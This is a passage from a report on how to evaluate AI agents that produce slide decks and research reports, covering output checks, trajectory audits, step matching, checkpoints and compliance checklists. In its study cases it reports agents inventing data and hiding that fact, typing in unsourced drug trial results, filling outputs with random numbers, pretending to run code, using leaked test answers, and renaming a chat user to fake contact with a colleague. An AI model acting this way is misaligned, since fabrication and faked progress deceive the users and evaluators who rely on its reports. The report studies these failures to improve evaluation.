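Zhao and colleagues have a separate rule for important charts. A chart gets 1 if its key values, labels and relationships match the original, 0.5 if only secondary details are missing, and 0 if its figures contradict the original. Slide 7 would get 0. If it were one of four equally important charts and the other three were right, the deck would score 7.5 out of 10 for chart fidelity, a much larger loss than under either of the other rules. But this score is averaged with seven others, so the total falls by only about 3 points out of 100.

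Checking claims one at a time also suits long written reports, which consist largely of claims. Reports add citations, so a grader has to check whether each cited source exists and then whether it supports the sentence that cites it. Slide 7 would pass if the grader checked only that the source exists, because its chart cites a real report that contains a table of sales by region. A source can support the sentence and still be wrong, which neither check would reveal.

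If the evaluator knows in advance which evidence an answer needs, the grader can look for missing citations as well as bad ones. Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *AppSci-Bench*, do this for agents that answer managers' questions from a customer database. Half of the score is for the answer and half for the records that the agent cites as evidence. The measure resembles F1, which combines precision P (the share of cited records that belong in the answer) with recall R (the share of necessary records that the agent cites):

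F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose an answer depends on four records, and the agent cites three of them and two irrelevant ones. Precision is then 3/5, recall is 3/4 and F1 is 0.67. Citing everything in the database would give perfect recall but very low precision, so padding the list does not help. Srivastava and colleagues had to reconstruct which records were necessary for each question and describe the result as approximate, so the scores are better for comparing agents than for judging one agent alone.

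Another of their tasks involves a written review of a commercial contract. The list of policy violations counts for 40% of the score, the explanations for 30%, the quoted passages for 20%, and the overall verdict on whether the contract complies for only 10%. A review could reach the wrong verdict and still score 90%, even though the verdict may be the only part a busy manager reads. For most research reports, nobody has a complete list of the right evidence, so the grader can check the citations that are there but cannot reliably identify the ones that are missing.

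### Measuring contrast, color and rhythm

Some qualities need no judge, because a program can calculate them from the pixels. Yang and colleagues measure four. For legibility, their program finds the text on each slide and compares the lightest and darkest parts of that area. It first calculates the luminance L, or brightness as people perceive it, from the red, green and blue values after a standard correction:

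L = 0.2126R + 0.7152G + 0.0722B.

Green has the largest weight because the eye is most sensitive to it. The contrast ratio and the score are

c = (L_max + 0.05) / (L_min + 0.05), and score = ln(c) / ln(21).

Black text on white has L_max = 1 and L_min = 0, so its contrast ratio c is 21 and it scores 1. Light gray text on white has a ratio of about 1.6 and scores 0.16. The program measures each text area separately because a slide with strong contrast overall may still contain dark gray text on a black panel.

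Two of the other measures concern color. For harmony, the program compares the hues on each slide with standard color schemes, such as neighboring or opposite hues on the color wheel, and takes off points if the slides differ too much from one another. For engagement, it calculates how colorful each slide is from the differences between color channels, so a completely gray slide scores zero. The deck scores highest if its colorfulness varies from slide to slide by a target amount.

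The fourth measure, rhythm, borrows an idea from medicine. Doctors measure how much the time between heartbeats varies. Yang and colleagues do the same with visual clutter, taking the difference Δ between the clutter scores of each pair of neighboring slides:

RMSSD = √(ΣΔ² / (N − 1)),

where N is the number of slides. Four slides with clutter scores of 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6 give 0.2. The same slides in the order 0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 give about 0.12, because the clutter changes only once. The rhythm score combines this variation with the average level of clutter, on the theory that an audience tires of a long run of equally dense slides.

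An image-generating mode of the product Skywork had the highest total for aesthetics, 27.28, and Quark had the lowest, 16.86. The total is a simple sum of four parts, but they do not influence it equally. Rhythm scores ranged from 6.33 to 15.01 across the nine systems, while legibility scores ranged only from 4.13 to 5.72. Ranking the systems by rhythm alone gives the same order as the total except for two swaps between neighbors, so the total mostly reflects pacing rather than beauty in general.

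These formulas give the same result every time, which can't be guaranteed with a model judge. But the paper gives conflicting values for some of their constants, so the released code is a safer guide for reproducing the scores. The formulas also don't measure what the slides say. Replacing the invented sales figures with the real ones would hardly change the scores if the bars stayed about the same size.

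### Whether someone can edit the file

Yang and colleagues score editability by inspecting the file itself and assigning it one of six levels. The table shows which products reached each level in January 2026.

| Level | What the file allows | Products at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing: each slide is a flat picture | NotebookLM |
| 1 | A person can edit the text, but it may be in fragments | Image modes of Kimi and Skywork |
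| 2 | Graphics stay sharp at any size, and paragraphs stay in one piece | Gamma, Zhipu, and the other modes of Kimi and Skywork |
| 3 | Related shapes form groups, and a master slide controls the layout | Quark |
| 4 | Charts are real chart objects with their data attached | None |
| 5 | Animations, video and audio work | None |

Under the knockout rule, the evaluator starts at the lowest level and stops at the first one whose requirements the file does not meet. Nothing above that level counts, so a deck with perfect animations but static drawings in place of real charts stays at level 3. *PresentBench* instead averages scores, so strength in one area can make up for weakness in another.

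If the agent saved the sales chart on slide 7 as an ordinary picture, the chart would blur when enlarged, and the whole board deck would be rated no higher than level 1. A real chart object would contain the same invented figures, but someone who found the error could correct them in a minute.

A knockout rule makes sense when each level depends on the one below, which is true of text and paragraphs but less so of master slides and charts. A deck with real charts and no master slide would stop at level 2, although an analyst who updates the figures every quarter might prefer it to a level 3 deck with no real charts.

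The file format also limits the level a deck can reach. A PDF gets level 0 automatically, and a deck viewed in a web browser can reach level 2 at most, because the evaluator cannot inspect its master slides or chart data. A low level may therefore reflect the vendor's choice of export format.

Some products' results depend heavily on the scoring method. NotebookLM ranked first of eight in *PresentBench*, but in *SlidesGen-Bench* its quiz score was below the 81.1% average and it ranked last for editability. Quark ranked first for editability in *SlidesGen-Bench* but last for aesthetics. The two benchmarks used different tasks and possibly different versions of NotebookLM, so their results don't establish how good it is, but someone who must edit the slides has good reason to ignore its first place in *PresentBench*.

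### Web pages

Many of these measures also apply to web pages. Ge and colleagues adapted their four similarity scores from Design2Code, a benchmark in which models rebuild web pages from screenshots. Contrast formulas and model judges work the same way on images of web pages and slides.

A screenshot shows only one state of the page. If the company published its sales figures as a web page with a menu for choosing a region, the screenshot would look the same whether or not the menu worked. Testing the menu takes a program or an agent that opens the page in a browser, chooses each region and checks that the chart changes to the right figures. The page should also be tested on a narrow screen, since a layout that looks good on a laptop may not display properly on a phone. Somebody has to decide in advance what should happen in each test, and a page can get a perfect score even if a feature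 that nobody thought to test is broken.

### The file and the agent's description of it

A grader may score a deck without opening the file that the customer receives. *PresentBench* converts PowerPoint files to PDF before the judge sees them, which removes animations and the data behind any charts. Srivastava and colleagues use three versions of each deck. The agent must deliver a PowerPoint file and a structured description that lists each slide's number, layout and elements. Three rule-based checks use only this description. For six content checks, a model judge reads the text and objects that a program extracts from the PowerPoint file. For two appearance checks, a judge looks at the slides as a PDF.

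The difference matters when the agent's description is wrong. If the description lists 12 slides but the file has only 11, a slide count based on the description still passes. A judge that reads the extracted contents would notice that a slide is missing, but might not notice text running off the edge of another. It could also miss the invented chart. If the chart is a picture, the extracted contents may show only that slide 7 contains an image, so the judge has no sales figures to compare with the report.

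The three checks on the agent's description of its deck account for 21% of the score, and the check that the sources support every claim and figure accounts for about 19%. An agent can therefore gain slightly more by describing its deck in the right format than by getting the facts right. These shares use the listed weights, which add up to 10.75. The paper gives the total as 13.25, but its figure of 21% for rule-based checks fits the lower number.

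*AppSci-Bench* scores also need careful interpretation because the models build agents to make the decks rather than making them directly. Each model interviews a simulated customer and builds a slide-making agent, which produces decks for ten new requests. The model does this three times, and the main score uses the lowest result for each request. If the three agents score 80, 70 and 30 on a request, the model gets 30, not the average of 60. This rewards reliability, but one failed build reduces the whole score to zero. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result for slides, 75.0. GPT-5.5 scored 0 in one setup even though its agents averaged 10.

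## The case for judging how the agent worked

None of the scores for the board deck can show whether the agent tried to read the sales table. People who want to judge the process see this as a serious gap, even if the deck is correct. A plausible file may be based on invented data, and a low score does not show which step went wrong. A shortcut that produced the right figures this quarter may produce wrong ones next quarter. Doctors, lawyers and auditors may also have to show how they reached a result.

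### Three risks in critical work

Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, argue that accuracy alone is not enough in fields such as medicine, finance and law. They describe three risks:

- **Untraceable failures.** If a planner, an assistant and many tools all contribute to a legal brief that cites an outdated precedent, nobody can say which of them caused the error.
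- **False confidence.** A healthcare assistant recommends a plausible treatment with a made-up rationale, and the doctor accepts it.
- **Knowledge corruption.** An unverified claim in a literature summary passes into other people's research and misdirects it.

The board deck could lead to all three. The board trusts the chart, and the sales team copies its figures into next year's budget. When somebody finally notices the error, the company can't tell whether the PDF reader, the model or the scan caused it.

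The legal and medical examples are hypothetical, but Gritta and colleagues saw similar behavior when they ran agents on research questions. Agents took an answer from a picture's caption without looking at the picture, read only the abstract of a paper, or pretended to run code. Some found leaked answers to the test questions online, so the researchers wrote five new tasks. An agent can get the right answer in any of these ways.

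One proposed remedy is a recommended protocol that specifies, for example, which tools the agent should use and which facts it must look up. A judge then checks the agent's trajectory against a checklist and gives it a compliance score. The argument for this is stronger for steps that matter in themselves, such as the identity check before a refund, than for steps that only reflect the designer's habits. If an agent adds five numbers correctly without the required calculator, the client is no worse off unless an auditor needs to reproduce the sum.

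Shortcuts are also hard to detect from results alone. Suppose an agent copies sales figures from a summary paragraph instead of the table, and the paragraph is accurate in nine reports out of ten. An evaluator who checks five decks has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of finding no errors, and would need to check 29 decks for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The shortcut would be visible in a single trajectory. More tests help only if the test reports vary as much as real ones, because the shortcut causes no errors when every summary is accurate.

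### Watching people and agents do the same tasks

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford were the first to directly compare how people and agents do the same jobs. They used 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They estimate that these skills cover 71.9% of the daily activities in 287 US occupations that use computers. They hired three freelancers for each task and gave the same tasks to four agents: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands running on GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. This produced 48 human and 64 agent trajectories.

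A recording tool saved people's mouse and keyboard actions along with screenshots. The average human recording had 5,831 actions, or 981 after a program merged consecutive key presses and scrolls. The average agent trajectory had 34. To compare such different records, the researchers turned each one into a workflow, a sequence of steps with a stated goal for each:

1. A program compares successive screenshots pixel by pixel and cuts the recording where the picture changes sharply, for example when the person switches from a browser to a code editor.
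2. Because zooming in also changes the picture, a model that reads text and images merges neighboring segments that belong together. Adjusting column widths, making a header bold and adding borders become one step, formatting the sheet.
3. The model writes a goal for each step and combines small steps into larger ones, up to the whole task.
4. A model matches the steps of two workflows, and the researchers correct the matches by hand.

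The main measure is the percentage of steps, counted across both workflows, that have a match in the other. If a person takes five steps, an agent takes four, and only one of the person's steps has no match, the result is 8/9, or 89%. Wang, Shao and colleagues report that human and agent workflows shared 83.0% of their steps, in the same order 99.8% of the time. In their detailed results, the match was 74.6% across all pairs of people and agents, and 84.4% when agents that reached the end of the task were paired with people who worked without AI, so the 83.0% seems to describe the more capable agents. Two people doing the same task matched on 83.5% of steps.

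The resemblance largely disappears at a finer level of detail. Agents used programs in 93.8% of cases, even for design. For a company's landing page, one agent drew the page with a Python image library and another wrote HTML. Within each matched step, the agents' smaller steps matched those of people who used programs 34.9% of the time, and those of people who didn't 7.1% of the time. This matters for slides because a person who arranges a slide by hand sees it the whole time, while an agent that writes a script doesn't see the slide until it renders one, and the trajectory shows whether the agent ever looked at it.

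Agents were much faster and cheaper than people, but less successful. On tasks that both completed, agents took 88.3% less time. In the paper's table of results, people had a success rate of 84.6%, while the four agents had rates between 34.5% and 53.0%. Workflows that look much alike can evidently lead to very different results.

### The bills and the annual reports

A workflow can look familiar and still go wrong. In one case from the study, an agent had to copy data from images of bills into a spreadsheet. It couldn't extract the figures, so it made up plausible ones and delivered the spreadsheet without saying so, even in its visible reasoning.

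In the other case, a user gave the agent companies' annual reports to write about. The agent had trouble extracting numbers from a PDF and searched the web for annual reports instead. Since such reports are public, the search might only have wasted time. If the files had been a company's private accounts, the agent might have found nothing useful or used the wrong figures. The user might not be able to tell from the finished report that the agent had set aside their files.

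The bills case also exposed a weakness in the researchers' method. The workflow their tool produced often just restated the user's instruction. One step read roughly "create a script to extract data from the five receipts", while the agent was actually making up five entries and exporting them to Excel. A judge who read only this summary would have approved the step, so judging the process requires the underlying record, including the script's contents and each tool's output. For ChatGPT Agent and Manus, Wang, Shao and colleagues had only what the products' interfaces displayed, and had to infer many actions from the agents' own descriptions.

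### Fabrication in newer agents

The agents in that study date from 2025, and the paper gives no overall rate of fabrication. In April 2026, Lau and colleagues examined failed runs on their banking tasks. For each run, a model identified the first step where the agent clearly went wrong. The share of these failures attributed to fabrication and missing support ranged from 10.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 25.3% for Claude Opus 4.5. These are shares of failures, not of all decks and spreadsheets. Counting only the earliest mistake may also hide some fabrications. For the board deck, the earliest mistake might be giving up on the table after one attempt, which would count as a retrieval failure.

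One of their cases closely resembles slide 7. GPT-5.4 was making a slide deck comparing several drugs, and the request called for footnotes naming the trials and sources. The agent wrote that it needed a firmer source for one drug, eblasakimab, to avoid relying only on memory. It searched for the manufacturer's regulatory filings and found none. It then typed specific trial results into the script that built the deck.

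Kaynar and colleagues deliberately broke agents' tools. When the fault persisted, agents that retried a visibly failing call at most once ended with a confident wrong answer in 20.7% of runs, compared with 7.0% when they retried three or more times. Agents that kept trying mostly ended by reporting that they had no result. This is only a correlation, but the board deck's agent, which never retried, fits the pattern.

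The same team tested a way to catch bad answers before delivery. A program takes the main values from the agent's answer and rejects the answer if none of them appears in any tool's output. For totals and averages, it repeats the calculation from the rows that the agent retrieved. A second model monitors the run for other problems and suggests corrections. Together, these measures reduced confident wrong answers from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. An earlier version, which only asked a model whether the answer was fabricated, did badly. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones.

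The program would reject the invented sales figures, as long as it did not count the output of the agent's own charting script as evidence. It would not catch the agent that added up only half the revenue rows, because the total matches the rows that agent received. A trajectory check can show that a figure came from a tool, but not that the tool returned all the data.

Evidence about the newest models is more limited. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a conversation in September 2026 in which Claude Fable 5 helped write the paper itself. The model presented accurate tables from the experiment's files alongside three unsupported claims about the paper's design, which the author noticed only by questioning inconsistencies. Agents newer than those of 2025 clearly still fabricate, but this single case can't show how often the best current ones do.

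### Finding the step that failed

A developer who knows which step failed may be able to fix it. When Wang, Shao and colleagues gave the agent a description of how people had handled the bills, it opened them one at a time and filled in the spreadsheet correctly. In a data-analysis task, Manus got stuck looking for files, and a description of the human workflow did not help. After a person found the files, the agent completed the analysis, and the work took 68.7% less time than when a person did it alone. A developer could not have identified the right remedy from a low score on either task.

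Errors are harder to trace when several agents share the work. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studies three open-source deep research systems in which searchers summarize web pages, researchers turn the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. For each badly supported sentence in the report, its method checks whether the agent that wrote the sentence had support for it in its inputs and passed on the right citations. If so, the method checks the agent that supplied the input, and continues back until it finds an error or reaches an original document.

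In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 84.7% of the errors in final reports came from the orchestrator. Yet only 30.9% of the sentences sampled from the orchestrator's work contained mistakes, compared with 70.8% of those sampled from the researcher's. Many of the researcher's mistakes evidently never reached the report. About 31% of the errors in final reports were unsupported claims, and the rest were problems with citations.

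Hirsch and colleagues then tried two simple changes: telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information, and giving it extracts from the sources instead of the researcher's notes. Each change raised the share of properly supported claims from 64.5% to about 70%, though standard errors of three to four points make the size of the gain uncertain. The systems' overall quality score stayed at about 52.5, so a developer looking only at that score would have seen no improvement. Better support can be measured in the finished report, but the researchers got the idea for each fix by examining the process.

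### Following errors through a research trajectory

Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, audited whole trajectories from six deep research agents. They treat research as a repeated loop of planning, searching and summarizing, and distinguish four types of error, which they call hallucinations:

- **Propagation:** a later action builds on an earlier false or unsupported claim.
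- **Intent:** the agent misreads the request or neglects one of its conditions.
- **Noise-induced:** the agent retrieves relevant evidence but doesn't use it.
- **Grounding:** the agent makes a claim that nothing it retrieved supports, or cites the wrong document for it.

The evaluation splits the request into conditions, the plans into actions and the summaries into claims. In the table, "unsupported" and "wrong source" are percentages of claims, "neglected" is the percentage of conditions that the agent did not address, and "propagated" is a percentage of planned actions. Unused evidence is scored from 0 to 1. Lower is better for every score.

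| System | Unsupported | Wrong source | Unused evidence | Neglected | Propagated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0 | 11.0 | 0.28 | 18.8 | 1.1 |
| OpenAI | 14.6 | 7.5 | 0.31 | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| Perplexity | 9.8 | 12.2 | 0.39 | 18.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen | 11.5 | 11.4 | 0.24 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| Grok | 15.1 | 12.6 | 0.48 | not visible | not visible |
| Salesforce | 10.6 | 21.4 | 0.10 | 28.5 | 0.9 |

These figures do not measure how often the agents make errors in ordinary use. Zhan and colleagues chose 75 of the 100 tasks because two other agents had made many errors on them, and altered the remaining 25 so that they had no answer. "Unsupported" also covers more than invented data, since it includes true statements for which the agent had found no evidence.

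Unused evidence is perhaps the best argument here for looking at the process, since a reader of the report cannot know what the agent found and left out. To measure it, a program groups the retrieved passages by topic and ranks the groups by relevance. Each group that the agent ignored gets a penalty of

P = S × N / R,

where S is the number of passages in the group, R is its rank (1 for the most relevant) and N is the number of lower-ranked groups that the agent did use. The score is the total penalty divided by an estimate of the worst possible total. Suppose there are four groups of three passages each, and the agent ignores one. Ignoring the most relevant group gives a penalty of 3 × 3 / 1 = 9, the worst case, so the score is 1. Ignoring the third gives 3 × 1 / 3 = 1, and a score of 0.11. The agents used fewer passages late in their research, even when those passages were more relevant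 than earlier ones.

An early error can affect a report's conclusions even if the report never states it. For example, an agent might note, without evidence, that a competitor has left Brazil. It then searches for firms that could take over the competitor's customers, and its report recommends expanding there. Every fact about those firms may have a sound source, but the recommendation depends on an event that never happened. If the report doesn't repeat the claim that the competitor left, checking its sentences one by one may not reveal the problem.

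Zhan and colleagues traced such chains by linking later errors to earlier ones that appeared to support them. Only three systems showed enough of their work for this. In the Gemini and OpenAI agents, more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the run. The Salesforce agent had a larger share of its errors late in the run. But the last column of the table shows that few planned actions were based on earlier errors. Some of the links may also reflect repetition rather than cause, because a claim that restates an earlier one can look like its consequence.

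These findings seem to conflict with the AI-Q result, in which most errors began with the last agent in the chain. The systems differ, but so do the rules for assigning blame. Hirsch and colleagues work backward and stop at the first fault they find. If a researcher agent invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the orchestrator may get all the blame. Zhan and colleagues trace errors back to their earliest source. Developers should therefore check how an audit assigns blame before using its percentages to decide where to intervene.

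The audits also make mistakes. On 50 sentences, Hirsch and colleagues' method agreed with human annotators 76% of the time. Zhan and colleagues' claim checker was right 95.2% of the time on a standard set of claims about Wikipedia and 87.3% on scientific claims. Two annotators also reviewed 20 trajectories containing about 8,800 items. They found problems in 71% of the items they reviewed in the first round and about 4% in the third. They used their findings to improve the evaluator between rounds, so the rate may be higher on new trajectories.

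### When checking the sources is enough

Those who judge only the finished work have a good reply to the case of the bills. A person can easily read a bill, so anyone who compared the spreadsheet with the images would have found the wrong figures without opening a log. That comparison would also have worked better than reading the agent's own account, which left out the fact that the figures were made up.

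*PRBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can reproduce physics papers, gives some support to this reply. When their simulations failed, some agents filled the output files with fixed values or hand-fitted curves. The paper notes that such files are hard to recognize on their own. But fabrication coincided with very low scores for data accuracy, because the evaluators had correct results for comparison.

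The reply holds when the evaluator has the source, can read it and knows which part of it each figure should match, as with the board deck and many office tasks. Lau and colleagues give their automatic grader the same files and tools as the agent so that it can make this check. Comparing figures with the source does not explain an error, but a developer needs that explanation more than a client with a single spreadsheet does.

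New research often has no known correct answer to check results against. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), on agents for the Earth sciences, reports that after a failed download, agents filled variables named as model output with random numbers. An evaluator who saw only the resulting chart might have to repeat the whole simulation to discover this. A simple program can search the code for a random-number generator, and the developers now use such a program to stop the run if it finds one.

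Checking the finished report catches some citation problems but not all. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3% to 13% of the web addresses in citations were made up, and an evaluator can look for these using the report alone. However, in one literature review that *From FAIR to AWARE* describes, 7 of the 21 papers cited never appeared in the agent's search results. Looking up those 7 would expose any that don't exist, but a real paper cited from memory would pass, and might even support the sentence, although the agent had not read it.

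Sources can also change or go behind a paywall after the agent has read them, so Hirsch and colleagues check reports against the copies of web pages in the agent's log instead of downloading the pages again. In such cases, even someone judging only the report needs part of the trajectory.

The eblasakimab deck shows the limits of a source check when no source is available. A grader searching the same database of filings as the agent would also find nothing. It could fail the slide for lack of support, but it could not determine the real trial results. Only the trajectory shows that the agent had noted the missing source before it typed in the numbers.

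## How an agent's process is scored

Someone who reads the trajectory behind the board deck can see where the sales figures came from, but a developer who compares thousands of runs needs a score. The strictest scoring method compares the agent's steps with a fixed sequence. More open methods check only certain intermediate results or habits and let the agent choose its own route. The methods also differ in what they measure. Evaluators sometimes combine safety, speed and quality in a single "process score", even though an agent can follow every safety rule and still be slow, or work quickly and cheaply but invent figures.

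| Method | What counts as an error | Who decides what is required | Record needed | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step matching | A missing, extra or misplaced step | The author of the model sequence | The list of tool calls | Safety, if the steps matter in themselves; otherwise a rough guide to quality |
| Checkpoints | A wrong or missing intermediate result | The designers of the task | Files, messages and sometimes actions | Quality, as progress toward the goal |
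| Compliance checklist | A required step that the judge can't find | Experts in the field | The whole trajectory | Safety |
| Measures of repair | Late detection, needless changes, damage to good work | The evaluator, who must identify the faults | Every version of the artifact and a log of checks | Efficiency, and the quality of revisions |
| TRACE | A wrong answer, wasted steps, unsupported claims | The designers of the benchmark | The trajectory and the correct answer | Quality and efficiency together |
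| File history | A document that appears all at once | The designers of the dataset | Successive versions of each file | Whether the work looks realistic |

### Matching a model sequence

In step matching, someone writes down the tool calls that a good run should contain, and a program compares them with the agent's calls. Google's documentation for its Agent Development Kit, a toolkit for building agents, offers three levels of strictness. *EO-Gym* (2026), a test of agents that analyze satellite images, uses the same three:

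- An exact match has the same calls in the same order and no others.
- An in-order match contains the whole model sequence in the right order, with any number of other calls in between.
- An any-order match contains every call in the model sequence, in any order.

*GeoAgentBench* (2026), a test of map analysis, turns the exact match into a partial score, the share of the sequence that is identical before the first difference. *AuditKIT* (2026), a software package for evaluation, pairs as many of the agent's calls as possible with calls in the model sequence. Precision is the share of the agent's calls that are paired, recall is the share of calls in the model sequence that are paired, and F1 combines the two.

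Suppose the model sequence for slide 7 has four calls: open the report, run the PDF reader on the sales table, draw the chart and build the deck. The agent that invented the figures made exactly these calls. A more careful agent notices that the PDF reader returned only a title, so it also runs text-recognition software. It then draws the chart from the real figures, builds the deck and renders the slides to check them, making six calls in total.

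| Measure | Invented chart | Correct chart |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 | 0 |
| Share identical from the start | 1 | 0.5 |
| In-order match | 1 | 1 |
| Any-order match | 1 | 1 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.8 |

The run with the invented chart gets full marks on every measure because the program compares only the tool calls, not what the tools returned. The careful run loses marks for its extra calls, including the one that recovered the real figures.

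The program can also compare the inputs to each call. The charting call contains the sales figures, so comparing it with a model sequence that has the right figures would expose the invented ones. However, an exact comparison would also fail an agent that abbreviated the name of a region. *MCPEval* (2025) has a flexible mode that accepts an input if its similarity to the expected one is at least 0.6. This allows abbreviations, but it may also accept a request for last year's sales when the agent should have requested this year's.

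Another remedy is to list several valid routes. *AuditKIT* scores each run against the route that fits it best, but its paper warns that the resulting score is optimistic and is not independent evidence of success. *A Survey on (M)LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2025), which covers agents that operate graphical interfaces, notes that exact matching is unfair because agents often need to explore. Some tests therefore check only for a few critical states. For slide 7, one such state would be having the table's figures, whichever tool supplied them.

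The choice of rule can change the results considerably. In *EO-Gym*, GPT-4.1-mini used all the expected tools on 69.7% of questions but matched the exact sequence on 36.5%. GPT-5.1 used all the expected tools on 36.8%, but the matching score doesn't show whether it did the work badly or found other ways to do it.

*AgentLens* (2026) uses a looser comparison for programming agents, with a score from 0 to 100. Visiting the expected states in roughly the right order counts for 20%, and the share of those states that the run covers counts for 15%. The other 65% depends on the general shape of the work, with 30% for moving forward through the stages without backtracking or blind retries and 35% for having the expected mix of stages in the early, middle and late parts of the run. In the board deck example, the agent that went straight from an empty table to a finished chart would have a very tidy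 run, while one that kept going back to the table might not. This is a concern because, in Kaynar and colleagues' experiments, agents that retried a failing call several times gave fewer confident wrong answers.

Google recommends step matching for confirming that an update has not changed an agent's behavior and for workflows that require specific calls in a set order. For complex tasks, Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* and Anthropic both advise against a rigid sequence. The loosest check, which Google Cloud calls single-tool use, tests only whether one particular action occurred. It would confirm that an agent ran an identity check before paying a refund, but not that the customer passed it.

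### Checkpoints and partial credit

A checkpoint gives points for an intermediate result, such as a correctly extracted table. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) gives agents 175 tasks in a simulated software company, where they use internal websites and message colleagues played by a language model. The checkpoints cover completed actions, accurate data and communication with colleagues, and more important ones are worth more points. A program tests each checkpoint by inspecting files, websites, messages or the agent's actions. In 51 tasks, the program can also use a language model as a judge.

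The partial-credit score is

S = 0.5 × (points earned / total points) + 0.5 × F,

where F is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. In one example, an agent has to manage a programming team's schedule. It moves unfinished issues to the next work period (2 of 2 points) and notifies the people responsible (1 of 1). It then downloads the code but fails to run a script on it (1 of 2), and never gets to the report (0 of 2) or the manager's feedback (0 of 1). It has 4 of 8 points and scores 0.25. With 7 points it would have scored 0.44, and with all 8 it would have scored 1.

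Under this rule, one serious fault lowers the score far more than it does in *PresentBench*. If the sales figures were worth 2 of 8 points, the board deck with the invented chart would score at most 0.375, compared with 96.7 out of 100 on the *PresentBench* checklist.

The rule also makes average scores harder to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model that Xu and colleagues tested, completed 30.3% of the tasks and had an average score of 39.3%. Solving the formula for the first term gives about 48% of the available points. On the tasks it failed, the model earned only about 26%, so most of its failed attempts were not close to earning full points.

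Checkpoints take a lot of work. Twenty people spent about 3,000 hours building the tasks, and each task's checkpoints were reviewed by someone other than its author. Even so, UK AISI's *The Agent Company*, the UK AI Security Institute's new version of the test, reports problems with many of the original scoring programs. Some failed correct answers over small differences in format, and others required results that the task instructions had never specified. Xu and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem. They give full credit when a sound deliverable would otherwise get none because a program scored an intermediate step wrongly.

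Some checkpoints test the agent's conduct and others test its results. In one tax form task, sixteen correct answers are worth 5 points, and asking the right finance director about two ambiguous questions is worth 3. An agent that fills in the form perfectly without asking scores 0.31. That score is reasonable if the company wants the director to make those decisions, but harsh if the agent could have found the answers in the instructions.

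An agent can also easily fake contact with a colleague. In another task, an agent couldn't find the right person in the chat system, so it renamed another user to match. If the checkpoint had required only a message to someone with that name, the agent would have earned the points.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of long computer tasks, has an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task and applies all of them to the final state of the computer. The agent can therefore work in any order. The checkpoints judge the result in detail but not the process, so an agent that guesses correctly gets the same score as one that checks carefully.

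### Compliance checklists

A checklist can ask directly about conduct. Gritta and colleagues give a model judge the whole trajectory, including messages between agents that the user never sees, and a list of yes/no questions. The judge must not count a tool as used unless the record contains the call. It must also answer no if every tool that the agent used for that step returned an error. The compliance score is the share of questions answered yes:

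C = Σyᵢ / n,

where yᵢ is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and n is the number of questions. A risk-weighted version gives each question a weight wᵢ according to the harm that skipping the step could do:

C_w = Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ.

Here is a possible checklist for the board deck. Agent A invented the sales figures but otherwise worked carefully. Agent B got the figures right but skipped the routine steps.

| Did the agent... | Weight | A | B |
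|---|---|---|---|
| obtain the figures in the sales table? | 5 | No | Yes |
| compare every value in the chart with the table? | 5 | No | Yes |
| try another method or report the problem when a tool failed? | 4 | No | Yes |
| read the rest of the report before outlining the deck? | 3 | Yes | No |
| render all twelve slides and look at them? | 2 | Yes | No |
| open the finished file to check that it works? | 1 | Yes | No |

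Both agents have an unweighted score of 3/6, or 50%. With weights, A scores 6/20, or 30%, and B scores 14/20, or 70%.

The wording of each question matters as much as its weight. If the first question were only whether the agent had run a tool on the sales table, A would pass, because the PDF reader returned a title and no error. The third question has no sensible answer if every tool works.

Gritta and colleagues let experts in each field set the weights and say that no single set suits every risk. They gave more weight to improper tool use than to mistakes in reasoning. In their main example, an agent completed 11 of 12 steps but failed the other by adding up some numbers without the required calculator. Its unweighted score was 92 and its weighted score was 84, so the failed step carried about 16% of the total weight, roughly twice the average for the others. With a lower weight on that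 step, the same run would have scored higher.

Their checklists measure intermediate results as well as procedure. In that example, three of the 12 questions ask whether the agent named the right race or the right drivers. An agent that follows the protocol can therefore still lose compliance points if it misreads a page.

Because experts' time is expensive, Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, have a model write the checklists under rules set by people. Each item must apply to any valid solution and quote the task's instructions word for word, and a program rejects items that misquote them. The model wrote 713 items for 87 tasks. The items mostly state what the task requires rather than how to do it, so the score measures progress on the task more than adherence to a particular method.

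The judge in this method can answer yes, no or abstain, which would solve the problem with the third question above. It accepts only tool outputs and file contents as evidence, so an agent gains nothing by claiming that it checked a chart. The score is the number of yes answers divided by the total number of yes and no answers, so abstaining avoids penalizing an agent for a gap in the log. But if the judge can decide only two of nine items and answers yes to both, the score is 100%. Qin and colleagues therefore also report how many items the judge could decide.

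They used the method to test whether skills, which are written instructions for a type of task, improve agents' work. In 879 pairs of runs, the agent with the skill and the agent without it both passed or both failed, so a pass/fail test would have shown no effect. But the skill raised the checklist score by more than 0.10 in 20.9% of these pairs and lowered it by more than 0.10 in 18.7%.

In one run on a spreadsheet task, the log had evidence for all nine items, but the saved file failed the official test. Qin and colleagues can add the official result as a tenth item, but this only lowers the score from 1.0 to 0.9, which is still high for a spreadsheet that doesn't work.

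### How an agent finds and repairs its mistakes

Checklists specify steps in advance, but much of the work on a deck consists of noticing faults and fixing them. The survey by Wang and colleagues proposes five kinds of measure for this:

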